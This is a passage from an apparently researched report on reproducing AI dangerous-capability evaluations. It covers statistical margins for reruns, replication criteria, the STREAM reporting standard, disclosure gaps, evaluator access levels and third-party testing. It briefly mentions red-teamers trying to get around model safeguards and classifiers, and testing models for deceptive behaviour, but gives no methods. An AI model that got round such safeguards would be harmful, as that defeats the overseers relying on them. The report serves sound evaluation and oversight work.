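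All these margins for generalized accuracy are too narrow if the items come in related groups, such as several questions about one experiment. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a simple correction, which multiplies the variance by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

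where *m* is the average size of a group and *r* is the correlation within groups. If the 100 items came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3, the margin of 9.7 points would grow to 14.4.

### A developer's 44 per cent and a rerun's 38 per cent

Now suppose an outside team reruns the developer's test on the same 100 items and scores 38 per cent. If the team treats the two scores as coming from independent samples of items, the margin for the six-point gap is

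1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56/100 + 0.38 × 0.62/100) = 13.6 points.

By this calculation, the gap is well within the range of chance. But the calculation allows for the possibility that one team happened to get harder items, which is impossible here because both used the same ones. A paired analysis compares the results item by item. In Miller's version, the variance of the difference is

(Var(*s*_A) + Var(*s*_B) − 2Cov(*x*_A, *x*_B)) / *n*,

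where *s* is a team's score on an item and *x* is the model's true success rate on it. If both teams tested the same model in the same way, the success rates are identical and the variation between items cancels completely. The margin becomes

1.96 × √((*W*/*n*) × (1/*K*_A + 1/*K*_B)),

where *K*_A and *K*_B are the numbers of runs by the two teams.

| How the teams compare their scores | Margin | Could chance explain six points? |
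|---|---|---|
| As independent samples of items, one run each | 13.6 points | Yes |
| On the same items, one run each | 7.8 points | Yes |
| On the same items, one run by the developer and ten by the outside team | 5.8 points | Probably not |
| On the same items, ten runs each | 2.5 points | Almost certainly not |

Whether a given gap counts as noise or a real difference therefore depends on the design. The third row matters most for outside teams, who can repeat their own runs but not the developer's. If the developer ran the test once, the margin can't fall below 5.5 points, however many times the outside team runs it.

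The outside team can estimate *W* from its own repeated runs, assuming that *W* was the same for the developer. If the developer publishes the result for each item, the team can also compare the two sets of results item by item. With one run each, for example, both runs might solve 33 items, only the developer's run 11, only the rerun 5, and neither 51. Among the 16 items on which the runs differed, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5, in either direction, would occur by chance about 21 per cent of the time, which is consistent with the second row of the table.

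A value of 0.08 for *W* is realistic for agents. On a test with 500 tasks, it would produce a standard deviation of about 1.3 points between runs, which is within the range of 0.7 to 1.8 that Bjarnason and colleagues observed. Pairing also helps when comparing different models. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which used a programming test with 164 items, pairing reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8. Pairing and averaging over repeated answers together reduced it to between 2 and 4.

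Pairing has a limit, though. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that item difficulty cancels when an evaluator compares two systems, but not when the evaluator compares one score with a fixed standard.

Teams can use the same formula to plan a rerun. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real five-point difference on these 100 items, each team would need about five runs. With 40 items, each would need about 13.

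Even a gap far outside the margin doesn't prove that anyone made an error. Stahel (2025), in *Replicability*, notes that no replication copies the original exactly, so results vary more between studies than the random variation within them would explain. Two teams may use a model on different days, with different server loads and undocumented settings. If such differences shifted each team's score with a standard deviation of two points, the margin for ten runs each would rise from 2.5 to 6.1 points, and the six-point gap would fall within it. More runs by the same two teams wouldn't reduce this variation or reveal its size, so Stahel recommends more than one replication.

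### Four criteria for agreement

Researchers in other fields have argued for years about what counts as a successful replication. Scores of 44 and 38 per cent agree by some of the four criteria below but not by others. For the first criterion, we assume that experts score exactly 34 per cent on the same test. All the intervals are for benchmark accuracy.

| Criterion | One run each | Ten runs each |
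|---|---|---|
| Both scores are significantly above the experts' | No: only the developer's is | Yes |
| The 95% intervals overlap | Yes: 38.5–49.5 and 32.5–43.5 | No: 42.2–45.8 and 36.2–39.8 |
| The rerun falls in the 95% prediction interval | Yes: 36.2–51.8 | No: 41.5–46.5 |
| The scores are equivalent within 10 points | Not shown: the gap could be as large as 12.6 | Yes: the gap is between 3.9 and 8.1 |

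Under one criterion, two studies agree if both results are statistically significant. Heyard and colleagues found that 32 of 49 large replication projects used statistical significance to judge agreement. The criterion sensibly requires each study to be convincing by itself, and *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values* compares it to the rule in drug development that two trials must both succeed. But it can count a trivial difference between studies as a failure to replicate. *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (Buzbas and Devezer, 2026) cites Gelman and Stern's earlier result that the difference between a significant finding and a non-significant one may itself not be significant. With one run each, for example, only the developer's score is significantly above the experts', but it doesn't differ significantly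 from the other run's score.

The criterion is even less suitable when the developer claims that an ability is absent, because two small tests can both miss an ability that exists. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) describes a large replication project in which 80 per cent of 15 null effects replicated, compared with 40 per cent of 97 positive effects. A replicated null result is reassuring only if the tests could have detected the ability.

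Checking whether the two scores' intervals overlap is easy on a graph, but the test is too lenient. With one run each, the intervals would still overlap if the scores were nine points apart, although the margin of error for the difference is only 7.8 points. A stricter test is whether the developer's score lies inside the rerun's interval. This leaves out the chance variation in the developer's own score, so about 17 per cent of perfect reruns would fail. In the example, the developer's score of 44 lies just outside the rerun's interval of 32.5 to 43.5.

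**Prediction intervals.** A prediction interval is the range in which a rerun's score should fall if only chance separates it from the original. It accounts for the variation in both scores, so it is the best of the four for detecting a difference that chance can't explain. However, a poor original study is easy to replicate by this test. If a developer scored 45 per cent on 20 items and the rerun used 20 new ones, any score from about 14 to 76 per cent would count as agreement. With enough runs, a harmless one-point difference would count as disagreement.

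**Equivalence.** The teams decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and the scores count as agreeing only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. By convention this is a 90 per cent interval, because the method tests the upper and lower limits separately, each at the 5 per cent level. With too little data, the result is "not shown" rather than agreement, so this criterion is the most useful for safety claims. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the limit. With ten runs each, the data show agreement within 10 points but not within 5, so a team that chose the limit after seeing the results could get either answer.

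These better criteria are uncommon in some fields. *The Replication Assessment Problem in Software Engineering* (2026) reviewed ten replication studies and found that only six clearly stated the basis for their verdict and none used prediction intervals. AI evaluation reports would be more informative if they gave the gap with its interval, then said whether chance could explain it and whether it is large enough to matter. With ten runs each, the teams would report that chance is an unlikely explanation and that the gap is smaller than the 10 points they had agreed would matter.

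### Combining the evidence

Goodman and colleagues preferred to assess the cumulative evidence from all the studies instead of declaring that a result had or hadn't replicated. In the talk that the National Academies summarised, Goodman used clinical trials as the model. If one trial is significant and the next isn't, researchers analyse the two together to find out whether the treatment works, rather than treating either trial as disproved.

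Combining one run from each team gives an estimate of 41 per cent, with a margin of 3.9 points instead of the developer's 5.5. Readers told only that the developer's result was "replicated" would have had its 44 per cent and no better idea of how accurate it was, while readers told it was "not replicated" might have ignored it, even though it is half of the evidence.

Combining scores works less well when they really differ. If the two teams did ten runs each but tested different snapshots, for example, an average of 41 per cent would be misleading. The teams would do better to look for the cause of the difference before combining their scores. Selective reporting is another danger, as *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* warns. If a developer published only the lowest of several runs, the combined score would be too low.

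*The logical structure of experiments lays the foundation for a theory of reproducibility* objects that reproducibility differs from the accumulation of evidence because it concerns the result of one particular experiment. In evaluations, the gap between the two scores helps reveal errors and undisclosed settings, while the combined evidence gives a better estimate of what the model can do.

### When the model never succeeds

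Many dangerous-capability tests end with no successes at all. The usual formula for the margin of error then gives zero, as if the evaluator were certain that the model could never succeed. A better approach is to find the highest success rate *p* that would still produce no successes in *n* attempts 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 50 attempts without a success, the upper limit on the success rate is about 5.8 per cent. A model with that success rate would have a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, which could be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed. To bring the upper limit below 1 per cent, the evaluator would need 299 attempts without a success.

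The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the 50 attempts consist of ten on each of five servers. The upper limit of 5.8 per cent still holds for the average success rate on those five. But if the model either always or never breaks into a given server, repeated attempts on it add no information, and the sample size is effectively five. As many as 45 per cent of similar servers could then be vulnerable.

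If a second team gets two successes in 50 attempts, its result can be consistent with the developer's zero in 50, because a model with a true success rate of 2 per cent would fail 50 times in a row about 36 per cent of the time. Together, the teams have two successes in 100 attempts, which gives an upper limit of about 6.2 per cent on the success rate. If the two successes are genuine, they also show that the model can sometimes do the task, which the developer's test couldn't show.

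### Best scores and the number of attempts

A cautious developer may report the highest score from several runs. That score tends to rise with the number of runs, as it does with the number of scaffolds tried. If *F*(*s*) is the chance that one run scores *s* or less, the chance that all *N* runs do so is *F*(*s*)^*N*, which shrinks as *N* grows.

On the 100 items in the example, single-run scores have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and the best of ten runs is on average about 4.4 points above the mean. A model that averages 40 per cent would therefore have a best score of about 44 per cent. If an outside team ran the test once and got 38 per cent, run-to-run variation and the choice to report the best run would be enough to explain the six-point gap.

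Attempts can also be combined item by item, by counting an item as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. This measure is called pass@*k*. If the model succeeded in *c* of *m* attempts at an item, the estimate for that item is

1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With three successes in ten attempts, for example, a random selection of five attempts would include at least one success about 92 per cent of the time. The final score is the average over all items.

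One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34.4 per cent of tasks with one attempt and 52.9 per cent with five. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, five attempts would have raised the score to 88 per cent. The gain was much smaller because the agent succeeded repeatedly on some tasks, solving 15.5 per cent of them on all five attempts, and rarely or never on others. Such variation between tasks also weakens the analyst's argument in the password test that a 10 per cent success rate means breaking into about 65 per cent of the servers within ten attempts. That figure is right if every server is equally vulnerable, but if the model only ever breaks into the same four, the share of servers broken into is still 10 per cent after ten attempts.

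Two teams can compare such scores only if they use the same *k*. If a developer made ten attempts per item and publishes the number of successes on each, an outside team that can make only five attempts can calculate the developer's score for five. Estimating a score for more attempts than were made is much less reliable. A model that succeeds on an item 1 per cent of the time will probably fail all ten attempts, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once.

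## What developers' reports disclose

An outsider who wants to repeat a test of a closed-weight model usually has to start from the model report, and the developer largely decides what it includes. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM as a standard for these reports, partly so that readers could see what a report leaves out.

### STREAM's 28 criteria

STREAM expands an older checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests. Its three lead authors each drafted an expansion separately, merged their versions, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. They wanted it to add little work to a rigorous evaluation, and found a few sentences were enough to meet many of the criteria.

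| Group | Criteria | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What threat does the test concern, and which scores would rule the ability in or out? |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many items did the model face, and who or what marked the answers? |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version did the developer test, with which safeguards, prompts and tools? |
| Model performance | 3 | What did the model score, and over how many runs? |
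| Baseline performance | 5 | How well do human experts do on the same test? |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What did the developer conclude, and what evidence would have changed the conclusion? |

For each criterion, a report earns half a point if it contains every item on a minimum list, and a full point if it also contains all or most of the remaining items on a longer list. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. They give half points to recognise incomplete efforts made in good faith.

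Only information in the report counts. A developer that uses a public benchmark but leaves out the expert scores from the benchmark's original paper gets no credit for them. This is a little harsh, since someone repeating the test can look up the paper, but it stops developers from scattering the evidence across several documents, where readers may miss some of it.

### The criteria that matter most for a rerun

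The table below covers the criteria a second team would probably look at first. The last column lists what a report could leave out and still get full credit.

| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit | What a second team could still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Which versions the developer tested, whether any is identical to the released model, and whether each had its full safeguards | An estimate of the difference in ability, if the developer tested only other versions | Access to the version tested |
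| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active, and whether the testers tried to get around them | How hard the testers tried, or why they didn't try | The methods they used |
| Elicitation | A list of the methods, including prompting, sampling, tools and scaffold | Much more detail, including fine-tuning data, resource limits and temperature | The scaffold's code and the full prompts |
| Human graders | Their qualifications and instructions, whether grading was blind, and whether agreement was high | How many there were, how the developer recruited them, how they settled disagreements, and a statistic for agreement | The marked answers |
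| Autograder | The base model, a description of the rubric, and whether anyone checked its marks | Any modifications, an example prompt, how it combined repeated marks, and a statistic for agreement | The full grading prompts and sampling settings |
| Number of runs | A measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval | The number of runs behind each figure | The result for each item |

In McCaslin and colleagues' hypothetical example of good reporting, the developer identifies a near-final version of its model by the date and time it was saved. Outsiders can't request that version through a public interface, but they can tell that the published score belongs to a different model from the released one. The developer's estimate of how the two models differ may be a short description in words, because no established method exists for making one. A second team that scores ten points higher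 on the released model would learn from the estimate whether a higher score was expected, but probably not whether the difference between the models explains all ten points.

**Safeguards.** Where refusals affected the results, the developer should report how much, for example by giving the number of items the model refused. That number may be the most useful figure in the group for a closed-weight model, because a second team working through the public interface will also get refusals and need something to compare them with. The invented report also gives the time testers spent trying to get around safeguards (240 hours over six weeks) and the number of techniques they tried. Effort is a poor measure of success, because a team could spend 240 hours on methods that a skilled attacker would have rejected in the first week.

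**Elicitation.** To meet the minimum for this criterion, the developer of the password test could write that the model received a page of instructions and a command line, made ten attempts at each server, and ran inside a scaffold that executed its commands and kept its notes. For full credit, the developer would also report the limit of 200 commands and the temperature, explain how it designed the prompt and, if possible, include examples. It could keep the scaffold's code private. STREAM doesn't formally cover hacking tests, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend.

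A developer that uses an open-source scaffold need only name it. This is sensible because anyone can download the code, but without a version number, a second team must guess which release to use.

**Grading.** For human graders, the minimum requirement is to state whether agreement was high. That statement could be true even if most of the agreement was due to chance. Full credit requires a statistic such as kappa, which would reveal this. A developer that never compared its autograder's grades with anyone else's can still get full credit by briefly explaining why it didn't.

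**Number of runs.** The invented report gives a mean of 47.3 per cent over ten runs, with a 95 per cent interval from 42.1 to 52.5 and a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If that is the standard deviation between runs, the margin of error is 1.96 × 8.2/√10, or about 5.1 points, which is close to the interval's half-width of 5.2. The interval would then reflect how precisely the developer had measured benchmark accuracy (the model's success on these particular items), and would be too narrow for a claim about similar items. McCaslin and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the evaluator, so a report can satisfy the criterion without stating whether its interval is for accuracy on these items or on similar ones.

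### Attestations for withheld details

Some details are too hazardous or commercially sensitive to publish. STREAM doesn't penalise a developer for omitting them if the developer shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and the report includes that party's attestation. For example, a developer could withhold its methods for getting around safeguards if an institute attested that the methods were rigorous.

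An attestation makes a claim more credible, but it doesn't give readers methods reproducibility, because at best only the institute can repeat the procedure. How much it reassures readers depends on what the institute did. "We received the prompts" is much weaker than "we checked that the prompts followed good practice", and neither means that the institute ran the test again.

### What a high STREAM score leaves open

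STREAM rates the reporting of an evaluation, not the evaluation itself. A developer could fully describe a badly designed evaluation, draw the wrong conclusion from it and still get the highest score. McCaslin and colleagues intend this because a full description lets readers find the flaws, and they warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

Some disclosure requirements apply only in certain circumstances, and a reader often can't tell whether those circumstances arose. For example, a developer that changes a benchmark's scoring should disclose and explain the change. If it doesn't disclose the change, graders may never find out and may not mark the developer down.

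The total is also a poor guide to whether a second team could repeat the test. A single criterion, on elicitation, covers the prompt, the scaffold and tools, the compute budget and the sampling settings, which are four of the eleven parts of an evaluation. Five criteria cover the interpretation of results, including one on how long the safety team had to consider them before release. These criteria help readers judge a decision but don't help anyone rerun the test. If 23 criteria apply, a developer could fail the one on elicitation and still score 22 out of 23, or 96 per cent. An extended version of STREAM would probably need to split that criterion into several for hacking tests, where the scaffold and budget strongly affect scores.

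McCaslin and colleagues concede that a private model version or test can prevent replication, just as a private scaffold can. They limit the first version of STREAM to benchmarks and offer only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, which compare people working with a model against people without it. For these studies, they suggest borrowing from the reporting rules for clinical trials. A team repeating such a study would need to know who the participants were, how much time they had and what help they got, but a checklist written for question-and-answer tests barely covers these details.

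### Three model reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade the chemical and biological benchmarks in three model reports: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts separately assessed most evaluations against every applicable criterion and recorded the passages that supported their judgements. All three authors then met to settle differences, deciding a few by majority vote. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report. The authors also sent draft judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

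They counted 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently because they treated alternatives, such as the questions for human graders and those for autograders, as one. For each criterion, they used the best rating given to any evaluation in the three reports. Eight criteria were fully met by at least one evaluation, eight were partly met at best, and seven were not met even partly by any evaluation.

That is a generous way of counting, because it combines the best bits of three documents. Individual evaluations did much worse.

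| Model report | Evaluation | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended version of ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented evaluation | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented evaluations | 5 of 19 |

The denominators differ because some criteria don't apply to some tests. A multiple-choice test needs no human graders, for example.

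All three developers used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported expert scores but no intervals. A second team could therefore judge whether chance explained a gap between its own score and Gemini's, but it would have to guess for o3 and Claude. Google DeepMind's chart of six tests showed only that its model beat earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the chart and found that the model, which was given the easier version of the virology test, beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others.

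None of the three reports contained an example test item, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions. The missing elicitation details are the most serious gap for anyone planning a rerun. Elicitation is one of the seven criteria that no report met even in part, so all three fell short of STREAM's minimum for it, which is little more than a list of methods. Reed and colleagues say, however, that many model reports contain some basic information on elicitation. They suspect that developers withhold the rest because it could help attackers or competitors, and recommend giving it to an independent party that can attest to it.

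Example items ought to be easier to provide, since a single redacted question does little to help later models memorise the test.

Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or one with too little on chemical and biological testing to be worth comparing. So the average report in spring 2025 was probably worse than these three. But all three came out before STREAM, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time. Their counts are a baseline for measuring later reports, and can't show whether developers have since filled the gaps.

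The grading also involved judgement, and all three graders had helped to write STREAM. They published their reasons for each rating, so readers can regrade the reports and see whether the same pattern appears.

### Missing settings in the wider record

Chemical and biological benchmarks are a small part of AI testing, which *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) surveys much more broadly. The paper combines published results from leaderboards, evaluation software and contributors into one database covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are unrelated to dangerous capabilities. The paper gives the number of results as 101,843 in one place and 101,955 in another, a difference too small to affect the findings.

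The headline figures count different things, so it helps to set them side by side.

| What Reuel and colleagues counted | Number | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of a model, a benchmark and a specific score | 50,461 | 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun |
| Pairs of a model and a benchmark | 49,865 | 98.2% had results from only one party |
| Groups in which several organisations reported the same score | 181 | 51.9% differed by more than 5% |
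| Benchmarks | 635 | The median benchmark had 10.7% of the desired documentation |

The "specific score" in the first row matters because benchmark names are often ambiguous. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. In their database, that figure is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of a subset called MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. Someone who tried to repeat the result on the full benchmark would be running a different test.

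For an ordinary benchmark, the only required settings are the temperature and the maximum number of tokens in an answer. The token limit was missing from 95.6 per cent of the combinations and the temperature from 93.9 per cent. For agent benchmarks, the required details also include the software that ran the test, a plan of the evaluation and its limits. The plan and the limits were missing in every case. Even a complete record would often not be enough to repeat an evaluation, because Reuel and colleagues deliberately left details such as random seeds and hardware out of the requirements.

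These percentages cover only the settings recorded in the database. If a developer stated the temperature in the appendix of a long PDF and nobody transferred it, the result would still count as incomplete. This could also explain part of the difference between developers and outsiders. For 180 pairs of models and benchmarks with results from both, outsiders' records contained an average of 16.6 per cent of the basic settings, while developers' records contained 0.0 per cent. Some results came directly from evaluation software, which can record settings automatically, and others came from leaderboard pages. If outsiders' results came from the software more often than developers' did, that may account for part of the gap. Still, settings that neither a reader nor a program can easily find are of little use to a second team.

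The low median for documentation needs more caution because it probably reflects gaps in the study's sources as well as poor documentation by the benchmarks' creators. Reuel and colleagues looked for 28 pieces of information about each benchmark (unrelated to STREAM's 28 criteria), including its purpose, scoring rules and known limitations, but they had a matching descriptive record for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks.

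### Why organisations report different scores

The finding that 51.9 per cent of groups differed by more than 5 per cent is weaker evidence of a large-scale failure of results reproducibility than it seems, for three reasons.

The 181 groups are a tiny and unusual part of the record. Only about 900 model-benchmark pairs (1.8 per cent) had results from more than one party, and in 7.2 per cent of those the results differed by more than the threshold. The higher figure counts only groups in which different organisations had reported the same score. That comparison is more relevant, but it leaves only 94 cases of disagreement.

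The threshold also does not account for chance. On the 100-item test where a developer scored 44 per cent and an outside team 38, two single runs of the same model would differ by more than five percentage points about a fifth of the time, assuming the same variation within items. If the threshold means five percentage points, chance alone would therefore produce a fair number of disagreements on small benchmarks, but not in half of all comparisons.

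Finally, the organisations weren't trying to replicate one another's results. They often used different temperatures, numbers of worked examples or scoring software, which the database flags where it has the information. The audit found so many settings missing that readers usually can't tell how closely the procedures matched or why two scores for the same model differ. It therefore can't show how often careful reruns would fail.

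The shortage of results from a second party may be the more important finding, because even a careful reader cannot detect a mistake in a score that only one party has reported. Developers were the only source of results for 15.1 per cent of agent benchmarks, the highest share of any category, and for 0.8 per cent of safety benchmarks. Agent tests have the most settings to copy, and they are the usual way to test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack.

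### What official guidance requires

The main official US guidance on benchmark testing, NIST AI 800-2, is still a draft. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March, according to the agency's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST's list of announcements included no final version in early December.

The draft divides an evaluation into three stages: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, setting up and running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and mainly for the technical staff who carry out evaluations, whether they work for a developer, a customer or an outside tester. STREAM covers only the last stage. A developer that follows good practice when running a test will have most of the details that STREAM asks it to report.

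AI 800-2 also covers agents. The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cites it, among other sources, for advice on scaffolds, agent reliability and the isolated environments in which agents run. Neither document covers experiments on people. On 24 November 2026, NIST opened a separate consultation on such experiments by publishing *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for superintelligence. Comments close on 22 February 2027, so final guidance on uplift studies is still some time away.

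The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further by explicitly requiring reproducibility. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter commits them to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Code defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions. This definition is close to the US National Academies' and to methods reproducibility, but it doesn't cover whether others would draw the same conclusion about risk.

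The Code accepts peer review or a successful rerun by an independent party as evidence. A company can also give the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, enough data, code and documentation to make a rerun possible. This last option allows a company to meet the requirement before any outsider has rerun the test, and without including the necessary details in its public model report.

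## Independent reruns: access, withheld details and findings

To rerun a test of a closed-weight model, an outsider needs access to the version that the developer tested and the details missing from the model report. The developer decides who gets either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. When developers share more, they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

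### Why some details stay private

Developers and evaluators withhold details for three main reasons, each of which excludes different people. Hazardous content must be kept from attackers, who could learn from an account of how a model helped with a particular pathogen. Trade secrets, such as the design of a scaffold, must be kept from competitors, and test answers from anyone who trains models, including the developer of the model under test.

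SecureBio doesn't give developers the solutions to its private tests, and it reports only overall scores so that they can't see which tasks to improve on. It also keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and regularly checks whether models do better on the other tasks than on these. Withholding solutions and task-level scores makes disagreements harder to resolve. If a developer's own score were six points lower than SecureBio's, for example, the developer couldn't compare the results item by item to find out whether chance explains the gap.

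The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes a general scheme for sorting information about biology tests by who may see it. The Forum is an industry body whose members develop AI models.

| Tier | Who may see the information | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, models tested, example tasks, main findings and limitations, plus full methods and results for public benchmarks |
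| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and enhancements such as scaffolds and fine-tuning |
| 3 | Those who need the information to protect against the risk, such as the developer and some government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets |

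Someone outside the trusted networks could repeat a test on a public benchmark only if the developer had used no special scaffold or fine-tuning. Many experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but the Frontier Model Forum found too little consensus to put them in the first tier. It suggests publishing the hours spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of tools, but neither would let a second team rebuild the scaffold. The detailed methods of uplift studies would also stay private or within trusted networks.

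The tier can depend on the result. If a model crosses a capability threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. If the developer claims that a model lacks an ability, some experts want more transparency than usual so that outsiders can check the claim. This is sensible because weak elicitation can easily produce a false claim of inability. But readers who know the rule may take an unusually vague report as a hint that the testers found a dangerous capability.

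The Forum would allow wider sharing of a vulnerability once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. By then, the developer may have retired the vulnerable snapshot.

### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to help companies, evaluators and policymakers describe what an outside team receives. They don't say what each level would let a team repeat, so the last column below is inferred from their lists.

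| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's tests | What an evaluator could repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it before release, including helpful-only versions and checkpoints, read its reasoning and turn filters off | Brief assertions about the tests, plus the system prompt and tools | Tests with public items, but with a new scaffold and some guessed settings |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it, change the sampling method and see log probabilities | Detailed descriptions of the methods, plus sampling settings | Question-and-answer tests, fairly closely |
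| AL3 | Also view and change its internal states | Full internal reports and transcripts, plus the scaffold's design | Agent tests, fairly closely, and the scoring of stored transcripts |

None of the access levels explicitly includes the private test items, so even a team with AL3 access might have to recover the questions from the transcripts. But Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to give evaluation teams the test sets where appropriate.

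Higher levels give both deeper access to the model and more information about it, but a faithful rerun depends mostly on the information. If the developer ran its password test by sending text to the model and reading the replies, a second team can do the same with black-box access, as long as it has the servers, scaffold and settings. Looking inside the model helps more with new tests meant to find abilities that the developer missed. Charnock and colleagues say that companies needn't offer the same level on every dimension, so a developer worried about parameter theft could combine AL1 access to the model with AL3 information. That would probably help reproducibility more than AL3 access with AL1 information.

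Charnock and colleagues think leading companies can achieve AL2 now. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had received white-box access to a closed-weight model.

Time is often the tighter limit. Under the EU's Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, each had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators usually can't build their own scaffolds or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons.

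A longer testing period also has a disadvantage. The developer may keep changing the model, so a team that starts 20 business days before release may finish with results for a version that differs substantially from the one released. Short deadlines should be less of a problem for a rerun than for a new test, since the developer has already designed the items and debugged the code, but only if the developer hands over the code on the first day.

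### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

Outside teams don't always intend to repeat what the developer did. The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments distinguishes three purposes. Outside teams can examine the developer's own assessment (confirmation), test the same safety claim by other methods (robustness), or add expertise or staff that the developer lacks (supplementation). These purposes match the three kinds of reproducibility fairly clearly, though the Forum doesn't make the connection itself.

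| Purpose | What the outside team does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by replication | Reruns the developer's test with the same prompts and scoring | Results reproducibility, and methods reproducibility if the team works only from the written procedure |
| Confirmation by methodology review | Judges whether the test measures the right ability, without running it | Validity, which is separate from reproducibility |
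| Confirmation by holistic review | Judges whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion | Inferential reproducibility |
| Robustness | Tests the model with methods of its own | The underlying claim, as a conceptual replication |
| Supplementation | Helps to design or run the developer's own tests | Nothing yet, because this work is part of the original study |

A model report can easily blur the distinction between confirmation and supplementation. For example, "We worked with outside biologists" could mean that the biologists checked the result or that they wrote the questions. If they wrote the questions, the result still needs an independent check.

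According to the Forum, replication has revealed errors in how developers carried out their tests, unexpected sensitivity to small changes in the prompt, and biases in scoring. It gives no examples or counts, so readers can't tell how common these problems are. It also says that replication may require the exact prompts, the scoring rubrics and a near-identical model version, which are often difficult to obtain.

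Full replication is expensive, so assessors more often repeat only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Results close to a threshold are a reasonable priority, but they are also the most likely to be reversed by chance. If a model's true success rate in the password test is 18 per cent and the threshold is 20, a rerun of 400 independent attempts will reach the threshold about one time in six, even if nothing was wrong with the original test.

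This selection is also likely to miss low scores caused by poor elicitation, perhaps the most dangerous error a developer can make. If a model scores 2 per cent because of a poor scaffold, the result is far below the threshold and may surprise nobody, so it is unlikely to be chosen for a rerun. Repeating a few unremarkable low scores, chosen at random, would help catch such errors.

### What outside tests have found

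Outside testing is common. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published since March 2023, and counted 1,120 distinct findings. Faithful reruns of developers' biological and cyber tests seem much rarer. The best-known outside results come from tests that differed from the developer's in some important way.

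**SecureBio.** SecureBio's virology retest of o1 and o3 changed the answer format, so it was a new test and not a rerun. SecureBio has since assessed other models before release, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and published its own report on GPT-5.5. It runs some of its private tests on developers' behalf. If a model report quotes a SecureBio score that also appears in SecureBio's own report, the match confirms that the developer copied the number correctly, but it isn't a replication because both reports give the same measurement.

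**Government institutes.** The UK and US institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, before its release, and have also tested safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of their classifiers (filters that block harmful requests and answers), along with details of how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses. The institutes were looking for new ways around the safeguards. Such a test succeeds when it finds a weakness the developer didn't know about, so there may be no earlier score to reproduce.

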